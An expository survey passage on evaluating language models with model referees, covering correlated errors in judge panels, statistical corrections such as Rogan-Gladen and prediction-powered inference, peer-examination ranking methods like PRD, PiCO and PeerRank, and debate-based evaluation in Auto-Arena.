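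GPT-4's prompt explains part of its poor result. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was checking answers against its own knowledge as well as the answer key. When they added an instruction not to overthink, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel's lead over its own best member was much smaller than its lead over GPT-4, and on HotpotQA Claude 3 Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel.

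A panel can also dilute self-preference, because a model that favours its own answers has only one vote in three. On a harder version of HotpotQA, the gap between the panel's score and the human score had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across the models being scored, lower than for any single referee. GPT-3.5's was the highest, at 6.1 points.

### Nine referees, two effective votes

The jury theorem requires jurors to make mistakes independently, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far referee models fall short of this. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they choose the more plausible of two explanations. Each item also has labels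 from 100 people, and the most common of these counts as correct.

Kohli recorded each referee's errors as 1 and correct labels as 0, then calculated the correlation between each pair of referees. On MNLI, the average correlation was 0.391.

The effective number of judges follows from how averaging reduces random variation. If k referees have independent errors with variance v, their average has variance v/k. If every pair has correlation c, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)c. The effective number is the number of independent referees whose average would vary just as much:

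effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

More referees with the same average correlation could never raise this number above 1/c, or about 2.6.

Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority would be if the nine referees kept their individual error rates but made their mistakes independently. The last row is for pairs of answers from RewardBench:

| Dataset | Effective number | Panel accuracy | Best single referee | Panel if independent |
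|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Even unanimous verdicts were less reliable than they appeared. All nine referees agreed on 319 MNLI items, and 9.1 per cent of those verdicts were wrong. If the referees' errors had been independent, about 0.02 per cent would have been wrong.

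Choosing referees from different companies did not solve the problem. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason first raised the average correlation to 0.456. Weighting votes by each referee's accuracy, an idea some peer-examination methods also use, raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by only 0.2 points.

These results are consistent with Verga and colleagues' more favourable ones, because in both studies the panel gained little or nothing over its best member. Kohli attributes the difference to Verga and colleagues comparing their panel with the average referee, but their tables list every referee separately. Their main comparison is with GPT-4, which was not on the panel and was a fairly weak referee for the task.

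An evaluator can identify the best member only by testing all of them on labelled questions. Without such a test, a panel is still a sensible choice. The nine referees averaged 67.5 per cent accuracy on MNLI, so the panel did 4.5 points better than a referee picked at random would on average.

### Are the shared errors really errors?

Many of these items are ambiguous. Suppose the first sentence says that a man is holding a guitar and the second that he is a musician. If 52 people answer "neither" and 48 answer "follows", a referee that chooses "follows" is marked wrong, although almost half the people agree with it. If all nine referees choose "follows", that counts as nine shared errors. The panel's 72 per cent accuracy on MNLI is therefore a poor measure of how often its answers are unreasonable.

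However, ambiguity does not explain most of the correlation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. RewardBench, which has a fixed correct answer for each pair, had the lowest effective number.

Kohli also drew ten human labels at random for each MNLI item and found an effective number of 5.79, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08. Because the labels were drawn independently, this correlation can come only from differences between the items, such as how ambiguous they are. The models' correlation was almost five times as high.

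All of these tasks have a short list of possible labels. Referees may share more or fewer errors when they grade essays or review code.

### Larger panels and stronger members

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on the same three datasets and still found an effective number of only 1.97 to 2.23. They then asked how well the panel's split of votes matched the split among the 100 people. On this measure, the panel can score well by dividing 60 to 40 on a question that also divides people. The panel came as close to the human split as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people would. They project that doubling the panel to 64 models would add at most 0.12 of a person.

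The choice of members made more difference. Starting from the five or seven most accurate models, the researchers replaced one or two with models that ranked between 15th and 32nd. The best replacements raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, because the removed models mostly made the same errors as the others. The researchers chose the replacements using the same items on which they measured the final accuracy, so the gain on new items could be smaller.

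Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten referees from five small open models by giving each model two different prompts. On 1,133 RewardBench pairs, the average error correlation was 0.206, which gives an effective number of 3.5. They also compared several panels on the same 400 pairs:

| Panel | Referees | Effective number | Average accuracy of members | Majority accuracy |
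|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 10 | 3.75 | 63% | 60.3% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 1.64 | 87% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 1.41 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Strong and weak models mixed | 11 | 3.83 | 78% | 91.5% |

The panel with the lowest effective number was the most accurate. The effective number measures how much the members' errors overlap, and a panel of poor referees can have errors that overlap very little. (The figure of 60.3 per cent also counts ties as wrong, and 13 per cent of that panel's verdicts were ties.)

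The three strongest models came from different companies, but their error correlation was 0.56. Some of their shared errors may come from faulty benchmark labels, which would count against all three. On 300 safety comparisons, where the strong models were much less accurate, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3 per cent compared with 68.0 per cent for these three.

Shared errors can also make a small difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Ten referees who judge 100 questions produce 1,000 votes, but those votes are not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. In one example from Hossain and colleagues, a test that treated votes as independent gave a z-score of 2.03, just above the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. Treating each question as one observation reduced the z-score to 1.52. The same change made the result no longer significant in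 28 per cent of their random samples for one category of questions, and in at most 2 per cent for mathematics. Evaluators can avoid the mistake by averaging the votes on each question before calculating the margin of error.

### Correcting a score for known error rates

If people know how often a referee errs, they can correct its scores without changing any of its verdicts. Let a be the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate. The referee accepts a share 1 − r of the correct answers and a share a of the wrong ones, so on average:

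observed score = a + (1 − a − r) × true score

The referee that Cai and colleagues tested on MATH-500 had a = 33.6 per cent and r = 16.2 per cent, so 1 − a − r is 0.502. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time would score about 74 (33.6 + 0.502 × 80 = 73.8), and one that is right 60 per cent would score about 64, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 10.

Solving the formula for the true score gives the correction:

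true score = (observed score − a) / (1 − a − r)

For the first model, (73.8 − 33.6) / 0.502 gives 80 again. Epidemiologists have used this method, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

In practice, an evaluator has to estimate a and r from answers that people have graded. Dividing by 0.502 also doubles any random error in the observed score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a confidence interval that allows for both sources of uncertainty, and compares the correction with measuring the model's accuracy directly from the same human labels. If a and r are equal, the paper's formula implies that the correction can be more precise than direct measurement only when both are below about 15 per cent. None of the seven referees tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough for this, although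 GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

### When error rates differ between models

The correction works even if the share of correct answers differs between the human-graded sample and the test, as long as the referee's error rates are the same in both. An evaluator might therefore measure a and r once and use them for every model.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go wrong. Two referees graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. These are the estimates of its lead, in points:

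| Method | Mistral Large as referee | Gemma 4 31B as referee |
|---|---|---|
| Raw referee scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |

Both referees scored the wrong model higher, and the shared correction made the mistake much larger. When two models have the same a and r, the correction divides the gap between their observed scores by 1 − a − r. For any referee better than chance, this divisor is positive and below 1, so the correction widens the gap but never reverses it.

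For Mistral Large, 1 − a − r was 0.382 on Qwen's answers but only 0.094 on Gemma's, so it barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from the wrong ones. The shared error rates evidently came from Qwen's answers, because −12.7 divided by 0.382 is −33.

Using separate error rates removes this bias, but dividing by a number as small as 0.094 makes the result very uncertain. With Mistral Large as referee, the 95 per cent interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. Fiedler recommends measuring 1 − a − r for each model before comparing them, and making weaker claims if it is low or differs between models. In mathematics, the difference between models was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction turned a true lead of 0.3 points for Gemma into a deficit of 5.7 or 8.9 points.

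### Combining a few human grades with many referee grades

Prediction-powered inference is a more direct way to use human grades. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few reliable measurements and many machine predictions. For a benchmark score, the estimate is:

estimate = referee's score on all the answers + (human score − referee's score) on the human-graded sample

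Suppose a referee accepts 74 per cent of 10,000 answers. People grade 200 of them, chosen at random, and accept 82 per cent, while the referee accepts 75 per cent of the same 200. The referee was 7 points too strict on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 74 + 7 = 81 per cent. This is lower than the human score of 82 because the referee accepted a slightly higher share of the sample than of the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly better answers.

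This method makes no assumption about the kinds of error the referee makes, but it requires the human-graded answers to be a random sample of the answers under test. Each model therefore needs its own sample.

The margin of error depends mainly on how much the difference between the human and referee marks varies from answer to answer. With a poor referee, that difference can vary more than the human marks do, which makes the estimate less precise than one from the human marks alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by weighting the referee's marks according to how informative they are. If they are uninformative, their weight is zero and the estimate is the ordinary average of the human marks.

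The table compares the methods for a model that is right 80 per cent of the time, given 200 randomly chosen human grades and unlimited referee grades. The margins of error are in percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, calculated from the published formulas.

| Method | Referee with a = 33.6%, r = 16.2% | Referee with a = r = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades alone | ±5.5 | ±5.5 |
| Correction for error rates | ±10.8 | ±3.4 |
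| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.1 | ±3.1 |
| PPI++ | ±4.9 | ±2.9 |

With the poor referee, only PPI++ does better than the human grades alone, and the gain is equivalent to adding about 50 human grades. With the good referee, 200 human grades are as informative as almost 750 would be alone.

PPI++ also did best in Fiedler's tests, but it was not always accurate. In mathematics, its estimates of Gemma's lead were within about 1.2 points of the truth. In biology, it put the right model ahead but estimated leads of 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8. The referees were so poor at grading Gemma's answers that PPI++ relied mostly on the human-graded sample, which may have been unrepresentative by chance.

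### Evaluating a model that is better than the referee

Evaluators often most want to test the newest models, which may be better than any available referee. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that raw scores can then completely reverse a ranking. Suppose a referee answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. Two models also answer those 80 correctly, but the first gets 5 of the other 20 right and the second gets 15. On those 20, the referee marks correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct. The first model therefore scores 95 and the second 85, although they answered 85 and 95 questions correctly.

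A human-graded sample can correct this bias, but Dorner and colleagues proved that a referee can reduce the human grading needed only so far. If the referee's marks are wrong at least as often as the model's answers are, no unbiased method can cut the number of human grades needed by more than half. An evaluator who would need 1,000 human grades without a referee still needs at least 500 with one, however many answers the referee grades.

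The limit depends on how closely the referee's marks track the true ones. If ρ is the correlation between them, combining human grades with the referee's marks is at most as informative as having 1 / (1 − ρ²) times as many human grades alone. When the referee errs at least as often as the model it grades, ρ² is at most one half, so the factor is at most 2.

For example, suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 questions. The referee rejects all 10 wrong answers but also 10 correct ones, so it makes as many errors as the model. Only half of the rejected answers are wrong, and people still have to check how many rejections are justified. The formula gives ρ² = 0.44 and a factor of 1.8, even though the referee grades 90 per cent of the answers correctly. A referee that accepted every answer would also grade 90 per cent correctly, but it would save no human work.

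The proof makes several assumptions:

- Every mark is either right or wrong. For referees that give probabilities, Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit, but only for prediction-powered inference.
- People grade a random sample of the answers.
- The method uses only the marks, and not other information about the questions. Sampling separately from different groups of questions could help, but in their tests it rarely took the saving past a factor of two.
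- The referee errs at least as often as the model. If it makes only half as many errors, the limit rises from 2 to 4.

In experiments with models from 2024, the savings were usually below the limit. With GPT-4 as referee on MT-Bench, the factor was below 2 for every model. On MMLU, where referees had to rely on their own answers instead of the key, it exceeded 2 only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The factor also rose slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B when one referee was allowed to give probabilities.

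The last assumption often fails when the referee has an answer key, because a key makes grading easier than answering. A referee with error rates of 5 per cent can then save a great deal of human work, even when the model it grades solves problems that the referee could not. Without a key, judging can be about as hard as answering, as Tan and colleagues found on JudgeBench, so the limit is more likely to apply.

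## How do models examine and rank one another?

In peer examination, the models under test grade one another and sometimes write the questions too. The methods described so far rely instead on something outside that group, such as an answer key, a chosen referee or a sample of human grades. Peer examination takes little human work, and the models can write new questions for every run, which makes the questions less likely to have appeared in their training data. It is hard to know whether the resulting ranking is right, so researchers usually compare it with a ranking from human votes or from a benchmark with an answer key.

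### Four models set each other questions

Bai, Ying and colleagues (2023) developed the first clear form of peer examination in *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner*. They had GPT-4 grade 100 answers by LLaMA, and 18 of its verdicts were wrong, mainly because it lacked knowledge the questions required. They therefore had the examiner model write the questions itself and instructed it to include only those it could answer confidently. Human experts then checked GPT-4's answers to 100 of its own questions and found no mistakes.

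A single examiner may still favour certain topics or styles, and it can't fairly examine itself. Bai and colleagues therefore had four models take turns. Each wrote 100 questions on 20 subjects and rated the other three models' answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that received full marks:

| Model answering | Claude as examiner | ChatGPT as examiner | Bard as examiner | Vicuna as examiner | Average |
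|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | – | 98 | 100 | 96 | 98.0 |
| ChatGPT | 41 | – | 100 | 95 | 78.6 |
| Bard | 41 | 99 | – | 92 | 77.3 |
| Vicuna | 42 | 98 | 99 | – | 79.6 |

The models also compared answers in pairs. The researchers report an overall order of Claude, ChatGPT, Bard and Vicuna, the same as on Chatbot Arena's leaderboard.

This match is weak evidence. Four models have only 24 possible orders, so a random ranking would match the leaderboard one time in 24. The averages in the table also give a different order, with Vicuna second, and their rank correlation with the leaderboard is only 0.4. The reported order presumably comes from the pairwise comparisons, in which Vicuna did not serve as an examiner because its verdicts were inconsistent.

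Three of the examiners gave full marks to almost every answer, so their questions barely distinguished the models. Claude was much stricter but did not grade itself, so its average was the only one that did not include Claude's stricter marks. This explains most of its 18-point lead. When the researchers rescaled the marks so that each examiner's highest figure was 100, the four averages were between 97.8 and 99.7, and Vicuna was still second.

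### Choices that every method has to make

The designer of a peer examination has to decide who writes the questions, who answers them, who grades the answers, whether a model's grades for its own answers count, and how much weight each grader gets.

Four later methods take questions from existing datasets and have every model in the ranking answer them. They differ mainly in the grading. *PRD* (Peer Rank and Discussion; Li, Patel and Du, 2023) gives more weight to the votes of models that answer well. *PRE* (Peer Review Evaluator; Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024) first tests how well each model grades. *PiCO* (Ning, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts each model's weight as a grader until the weights agree with the models' scores. *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues, 2024) compares models in groups of three.

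| Method | Questions from | Graders | Grades for own answers | Weight of each grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-Model-as-an-Examiner | The models | The models | Left out | Equal |
| PRD | A dataset | All the models | Counted | Depends on its own win rate |
| PRE | Datasets | Models that pass an exam | Counted | Depends on its exam result |
| PiCO | Datasets | Other models, with the weakest removed | Left out | Adjusted to match its own score |
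| Triplets | Datasets | The third model in each group | Left out | Equal, or based on its own wins |

### Giving better models more votes

PRD assumes that a model that answers well also grades well. All graders start with equal weights, and their weighted judgments give each model a win rate. The algorithm rescales the win rates so that the best model has 1 and the worst has 0, divides them by their sum, and uses the results as the new weights. It then recalculates the win rates and repeats the process until the weights settle.

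Li and colleagues ranked five models on 80 open-ended questions, using human judgements of the same pairs as the standard. Weighted and equal votes both put the models in the same order as people did (GPT-4, Claude, Vicuna, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2). The weighting mainly brought the gaps between models closer to those in the human judgements. GPT-4's win rate was 74.9 per cent with equal weights, 80.2 per cent with the final weights, and 82.2 per cent in the human judgements.

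The final weights were very uneven. GPT-4 had 48.8 per cent of the total, Claude 37.7 per cent and GPT-3.5 about 5 per cent, while PaLM 2 had none because the rescaling always gives the last model zero. Claude, the second-best answerer, agreed with the human majority on only 60.7 per cent of comparisons, compared with 62.1 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 64.3 per cent for GPT-4. The difference between Claude and GPT-3.5 may be due to chance, but these results don't justify counting Claude's votes seven times as heavily. The weighted panel still did better than any of these three models alone, agreeing with the human majority on 67.3 per cent of comparisons.

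The "discussion" in PRD's name is a separate procedure in which two referees read each other's reviews and argue for up to four turns. On 140 questions, GPT-4 alone matched the expert judgements 72.9 per cent of the time, and 74.3 per cent after opening a discussion with Claude. It reached 77.9 per cent in a discussion with a second copy of itself at a more random setting, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on using a different model. The model that spoke first was also less likely to change its verdict.

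PRE measures grading ability directly. People label a small set of answers, and each candidate grades the same set. Models below a pass mark cannot act as reviewers, and the exam results determine the weights of the others. If w is a reviewer's weight and r its rating of an answer, the final rating is:

final rating = sum of (w × r) / sum of w

Chu and colleagues tested PRE on 11 models with 100 summarisation tasks and 100 questions that need more than a short factual answer. PRE agreed with human preferences more closely than any alternative in the study, including GPT-4 alone.

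*Auto-PRE* (2024) replaces the human labels with automatic tests, one of which checks whether a model's verdict stays the same when the two answers swap places. That test removes inconsistent graders, but a model that always chose the longer answer would pass it.

### PiCO's algorithm

PiCO also avoids human labels. Randomly chosen models compare pairs of other models' answers without knowing who wrote them. Each reviewer s has a weight w between 0 and 1, and model j's score G is the total weight of the votes it wins:

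G(j) = sum of w(s) over all votes by reviewers s in favour of model j

The algorithm then searches for the weights that agree best with the scores:

choose w to maximise the correlation between w and G

This is Pearson's correlation, which equals 1 when the points (weight, score) lie on a rising straight line. The algorithm also removes the lowest-scoring reviewer and repeats the search until 60 per cent of the reviewers are gone.

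Here is a small example with invented votes. Three models compare ten pairs of answers for A against B, ten for A against C and ten for B against C, so each casts 30 votes. (With only three models, each match-up would have a single outside reviewer, so this example also counts votes on a model's own answers.)

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes from reviewer A | 17 | 10 | 3 |
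| Votes from reviewer B | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Votes from reviewer C | 4 | 18 | 8 |
| Round 1 score (all weights 1) | 36 | 40 | 14 |
| Weight in round 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Round 2 score | 31.7 | 27.3 | 8.5 |

B leads in round 1 because of reviewer C's votes. A simple way to bring the weights closer to the scores is to set each reviewer's weight to its score divided by the highest score, 40. (PiCO uses a numerical search instead.) Reviewer C's votes now count about a third as much as reviewer B's. A's new score is 0.9 × 17 + 1 × 15 + 0.35 × 4 = 31.7, which moves A into first place. The correlation between the weights and the round 2 scores is 0.95. Another round raises it above 0.99 and leaves A first.

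Ning and colleagues ranked 15 models and used human rankings from three sources as the standard. These are the rank correlations (Spearman's rho) in their tests:

| Method | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRD | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| PRE | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Claude 3 as the only referee | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| PiCO | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

PiCO did at least as well as the others in every comparison, but the differences were small. Swapping two models three places apart in an otherwise perfect ranking of 15 models lowers rho by 0.03.

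Another test suggests that weighting by ability contributes little by itself. The researchers gave the best model in the human ranking a weight of 1, the worst a weight of 0, and spaced the others evenly between them. This raised rho by only 0.01 to 0.02 over equal weights. Reversing the weights, so that the worst model had the most influence, still gave correlations of about 0.7. PiCO's larger gain may come from nearly eliminating the weakest reviewers' influence. Both PiCO and PRE improved as the researchers removed more of the weakest reviewers, but PiCO got worse once more than nine of the 15 reviewers were gone.

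### How weighted votes can go wrong

The invented votes don't prove that A is the best model. If people preferred B, reviewer C would have been the most accurate grader, and round 2 would have replaced a correct winner with a wrong one. This happens when good answerers are poor graders, and the algorithm can't detect the error because the votes are its only input.

The method also fails when a majority shares an error. Suppose A is the best model, but B and C have the same misconception and reject most of A's correct answers:

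| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes from reviewer A | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| Votes from reviewer B | 4 | 15 | 11 |
| Votes from reviewer C | 4 | 15 | 11 |
| Round 1 score (all weights 1) | 25 | 40 | 25 |
| Weight in round 2 | 0.625 | 1.00 | 0.625 |
| Round 2 score | 17.1 | 30.6 | 19.8 |

A starts level with C and ends last. The correlation between weights and scores is 0.98, higher than in the first example after the same number of rounds. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that a ranking is correct. Kohli's results on panels suggest that shared errors are common even among models from different companies.

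PiCO's target also doesn't always determine a single ranking. In the first example, weights of 0.996, 1 and 0.975 give scores of 35.8, 39.5 and 13.8. The correlation between weights and scores is again above 0.99, but B is now first. Pearson's correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the differences between the weights, so almost equal weights can fit as well as very unequal ones. Ning and colleagues ran their optimisation 1,000 times with different random seeds and found that it converged reliably. This shows that their search is stable, but it doesn't rule out other weights that fit equally well.

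### Ranking models in threes

In the triplet method of Dhurandhar and colleagues, each of three models judges the other two, for example by checking whose answers are closer to its own. The model that both others rank last counts as the worst of the three. Dhurandhar and colleagues also worked out how much shared error the method can tolerate.

Suppose the two better models are right on 90 and 80 per cent of the questions. They must both be right on at least 70 per cent, so they agree on at least that many. If no two models ever give the same wrong answer, the third model can agree with them only when it is right. With an accuracy below 70 per cent, it is certain to come last. If two models can share wrong answers on up to a fraction m of the questions, the condition becomes:

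accuracy of the worst < accuracy of the best + accuracy of the second − 1 − m

With m = 0.2, the third model's accuracy has to be below 50 per cent. The method can still succeed when the condition doesn't hold, but it isn't guaranteed to. In simulations it did very badly on questions with few possible answers. Any two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are identical, so weak models tend to support each other.

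Longer texts can be wrong in more ways. The researchers tested two versions of the method on news summaries by 40 models. The full version weights each model's judgments by its wins in its triplets. The faster version needs far fewer comparisons but picks the overall winner at random from the last two candidates. On 3,000 articles, both scored about 0.89 on a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 and gives extra weight to the top of the ranking. A method that used the most common word pairs in all the summaries as the reference scored 0.81.

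The standard in this test was each summary's word overlap with a human-written reference, and the models also judged each other by word overlap. Part of the agreement may therefore come from using the same flawed measure twice. In a small test against human preferences, the full version ranked four variants of a chat model. It correctly placed the best and the worst but swapped the middle two.

### PeerRank

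*PeerRank* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) applied peer examination to 12 commercial models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model wrote 35 questions, 420 in total, on facts, reasoning, current events, creative tasks and practical advice. Nobody edited or filtered the questions. All 12 models answered every question, with web search results supplied only for current events. They then rated every answer from 1 to 10 without web access. A model's final score is the unweighted average of the other 11 models' ratings.

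The researchers ran the grading three times to measure bias: with names shown and answers in random order, with names hidden and answers in fixed order, and with names hidden and answers in random order. The final ranking uses the third run.

- Position: the answer shown first gained 0.39 points on average, and the one in ninth place lost 0.12.
- Names: better-known models tended to score higher when graders could see who had written each answer.
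- Self-ratings: most models rated their own answers higher than the others did, though a few rated them lower. The measure doesn't allow for leniency, so a model that gives everyone high marks also seems to favour itself.
- Own questions: models scored only 0.04 points higher on questions they had written.

The better models were also stricter graders, with a correlation of −0.755 between a model's score and the average mark it gave. Leaving out self-grades helps a strict grader, as it helped Claude in 2023, but the effect is smaller with more models. If one of 12 graders marks everyone a point lower than the others do, its 11 rivals each lose 0.09 points and it loses nothing. That difference could still matter for the top two models in this study, which were nearly tied.

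No outside standard exists for the 420 questions, so Margalit and colleagues tested the grading on two benchmarks with answer keys. On 264 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the 12 models' peer scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with their accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.76 on 611 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Peers also judged a model much better than it judged itself. On TruthfulQA, the Pearson correlation with accuracy was 0.90 for peer grades and 0.54 for self-grades.

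These results show that the group can recognise correct answers to questions with a definite solution. They are weaker evidence for the rest of the test, especially the questions about current events, where graders could not look anything up. Those questions had the lowest scores and the most disagreement. The researchers suspect that conflicting search results or invented facts in the answers caused this, but graders who don't know about recent events would also disagree.

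The ranking also depends on how the ratings are combined. When the researchers turned the same ratings into wins and losses and calculated Elo ratings, the new order had a rank correlation of only 0.755 with the original.

### AutoBench's nearly equal weights

In *AutoBench* (Loi, Muià and colleagues, 2025), the models also check the questions. A randomly chosen model writes a question, and all the models rate the question's quality from 1 to 5. If the ratings are high enough, every model answers the question and grades every answer, including its own. A model's weight in the next round is its average score so far divided by the sum of all the models' averages.

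This formula hardly changes the weights. After 40 rounds with 12 open models, the final scores ranged from 3.58 to 4.17, which gives the worst model 7.8 per cent of the vote and the best 9.0 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent each under equal weights. PRD uses the same idea, but its rescaling stretches the differences until one model has almost half the vote and another has none. AutoBench's weights settle quickly, which its paper presents as a sign of consensus, but weights that start equal and can barely move would settle quickly even without consensus.

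The models' scores on two benchmarks with answer keys served as the ground truth. AutoBench's rank correlation was 0.78 with MMLU-Pro and 0.63 with GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. When the strongest model, gpt-oss-20b, was the only grader, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.59. Twelve models are too few to measure such differences well, since a 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.78 runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.9. Some individual results also look wrong. AutoBench ranked Gemma 7B slightly above Qwen2.5 7B, although Gemma scored 7.7 per cent on MMLU-Pro and Qwen scored 36.5 per cent.

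Loi and colleagues also cite a larger public run with 33 models, whose results correlated at 0.87 with Chatbot Arena. They warn that the models could form an "echo chamber" by rewarding each other's weaknesses.

### Combining whole rankings

*LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) uses voting rules from election theory to combine models' rankings of answers. Six GPT-4o and Claude models ranked all six anonymous answers to each question, including their own, and each model's ranking counted equally. Of the several voting rules the researchers compared, the Kemeny-Young rule gave the most reliable results.

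This rule chooses the order that contradicts the graders on the fewest pairs in total. Suppose three graders rank three answers as ABC, BAC and CAB. The order ABC contradicts the first grader on no pairs, the second on one (A and B) and the third on two (A and C, B and C), for a total of three. Every other order has a total of at least four, so ABC wins.

Averaged over a whole dataset, the combined rankings came close to human rankings taken from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard that best fitted each subject. On GSM8K and on creative writing, they put 14 of the 15 pairs of models in the same order as people did. On a set of Chinese exam questions, they matched the human order for only 11 pairs. The combined rankings were mostly closer to the human rankings than a ranking by accuracy on the same questions, but on MMLU the accuracy ranking was closer.

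Agreement on single questions was much weaker. On a general set of questions written by GPT-4, the median correlation with the human ranking was 0.57, and on a quarter of the questions it was below −0.2. Much of this is expected, because the leaderboard shows which models people prefer overall, not which model answered a particular question best, so even a perfect grader would sometimes rank the leading model last.

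Gao and colleagues also tested whether self-grades affect the rankings. On the general questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its own answers an average place of 3.0, while the other models gave them 3.9. Combining the rankings reduced the effect of such biases, and they conclude that the results remain reliable with self-grades included. In mathematics, however, self-grades changed which model came first. With them, the newest GPT-4o model led with an average place of 2.25, against 2.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without them, Sonnet led with 2.33, against 2.51 for GPT-4o.

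## What happens when models set questions to defeat each other?

In adversarial peer examination, the evaluator rewards a model for questions or arguments that defeat its opponent. Models that only grade one another have no incentive to ask hard questions, and three of Bai and colleagues' four examiners gave full marks to almost every answer.

The reward is meant to address two weaknesses of fixed benchmarks, one of which is that their questions leak into training data. In *Auto-Arena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched the web for 100 questions from each of several tests. They found matching text for 42 per cent of the MMLU questions, but only 2 per cent of the questions that a model had just written for them. A looser search that also catches rewordings gave 41 and 28 per cent respectively, so new questions often resemble old ones.

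The other weakness is that strong models get nearly the same score. *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) lists MMLU-Pro scores of 94.2, 93.8 and 92.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6. An opponent model that looks for weaknesses can keep making the questions harder.

But all the models can also fail a question because it is ambiguous or its answer key is wrong. A grader has to decide whether each question is fair and which model won, and the main designs use different graders.

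### Auto-Arena: a debate before a committee

In Auto-Arena, one model acts as examiner and writes the opening questions, although it also competes in the debates. Two models, A and B, debate each question in three rounds:

- Round 1: A answers the question. B criticises the answer and asks a follow-up question, which A answers.
- Round 2: The same happens with the roles reversed.
- Round 3: A criticises B's earlier answers and asks a follow-up. B answers it, criticises A and asks a follow-up of its own, which A answers.

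In one debate, the question was how many ways the letters of "LETTER" can be arranged. The answer is 6! / (2! × 2!) = 180, because E and T each appear twice. Yi-34B got it wrong, and Claude 3 Haiku pointed out that Yi had miscounted the repeated letters and miscalculated the factorials. Claude then asked about "BANANA", and Yi got the factorials wrong again.

A committee of the five highest-ranked models at that point, excluding the two debaters and related models, reads the whole debate. Each member gives a verdict, reads the other verdicts and may revise its own, and the majority decides. For mathematics, reasoning and coding, the best judge also writes a reference answer.

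Each pair of models debates 40 questions. To save computation, a model meets only a few opponents of similar rank, as in a Swiss chess tournament, and the results go into a Bradley-Terry rating. A tournament of nine models cost about $45. These are its rank correlations with Chatbot Arena's human votes:

| Version | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.917 |
| No discussion among the judges | 0.883 |
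| No debate, only the first answers | 0.867 |

The full method reached 0.921 with 15 models. Zhao and colleagues report lower values for MT-Bench (0.829) and Arena-Hard (0.857) in the nine-model comparison. Neither value is possible for nine models without ties, so those benchmarks probably lacked scores for some models.

### Does Auto-Arena measure debating skill?

A model could win a debate by criticising well, even if its answers are no better. The committee of judges is instructed to choose the assistant that "follows instructions and answers questions better", but it also reads the attacks. In a debate about an infinite series, both models gave correct first answers, and judges who saw only those answers called it a tie. After reading the debate, they preferred GPT-4 Turbo, which had explained the theory more fully. GPT-4 Turbo may have understood the theory better, or the judges may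 just have preferred fuller explanations.

A debate can also help the weaker side. In a role-play task, Claude 3 Haiku began in a plain style, then adopted its opponent's more suitable style.

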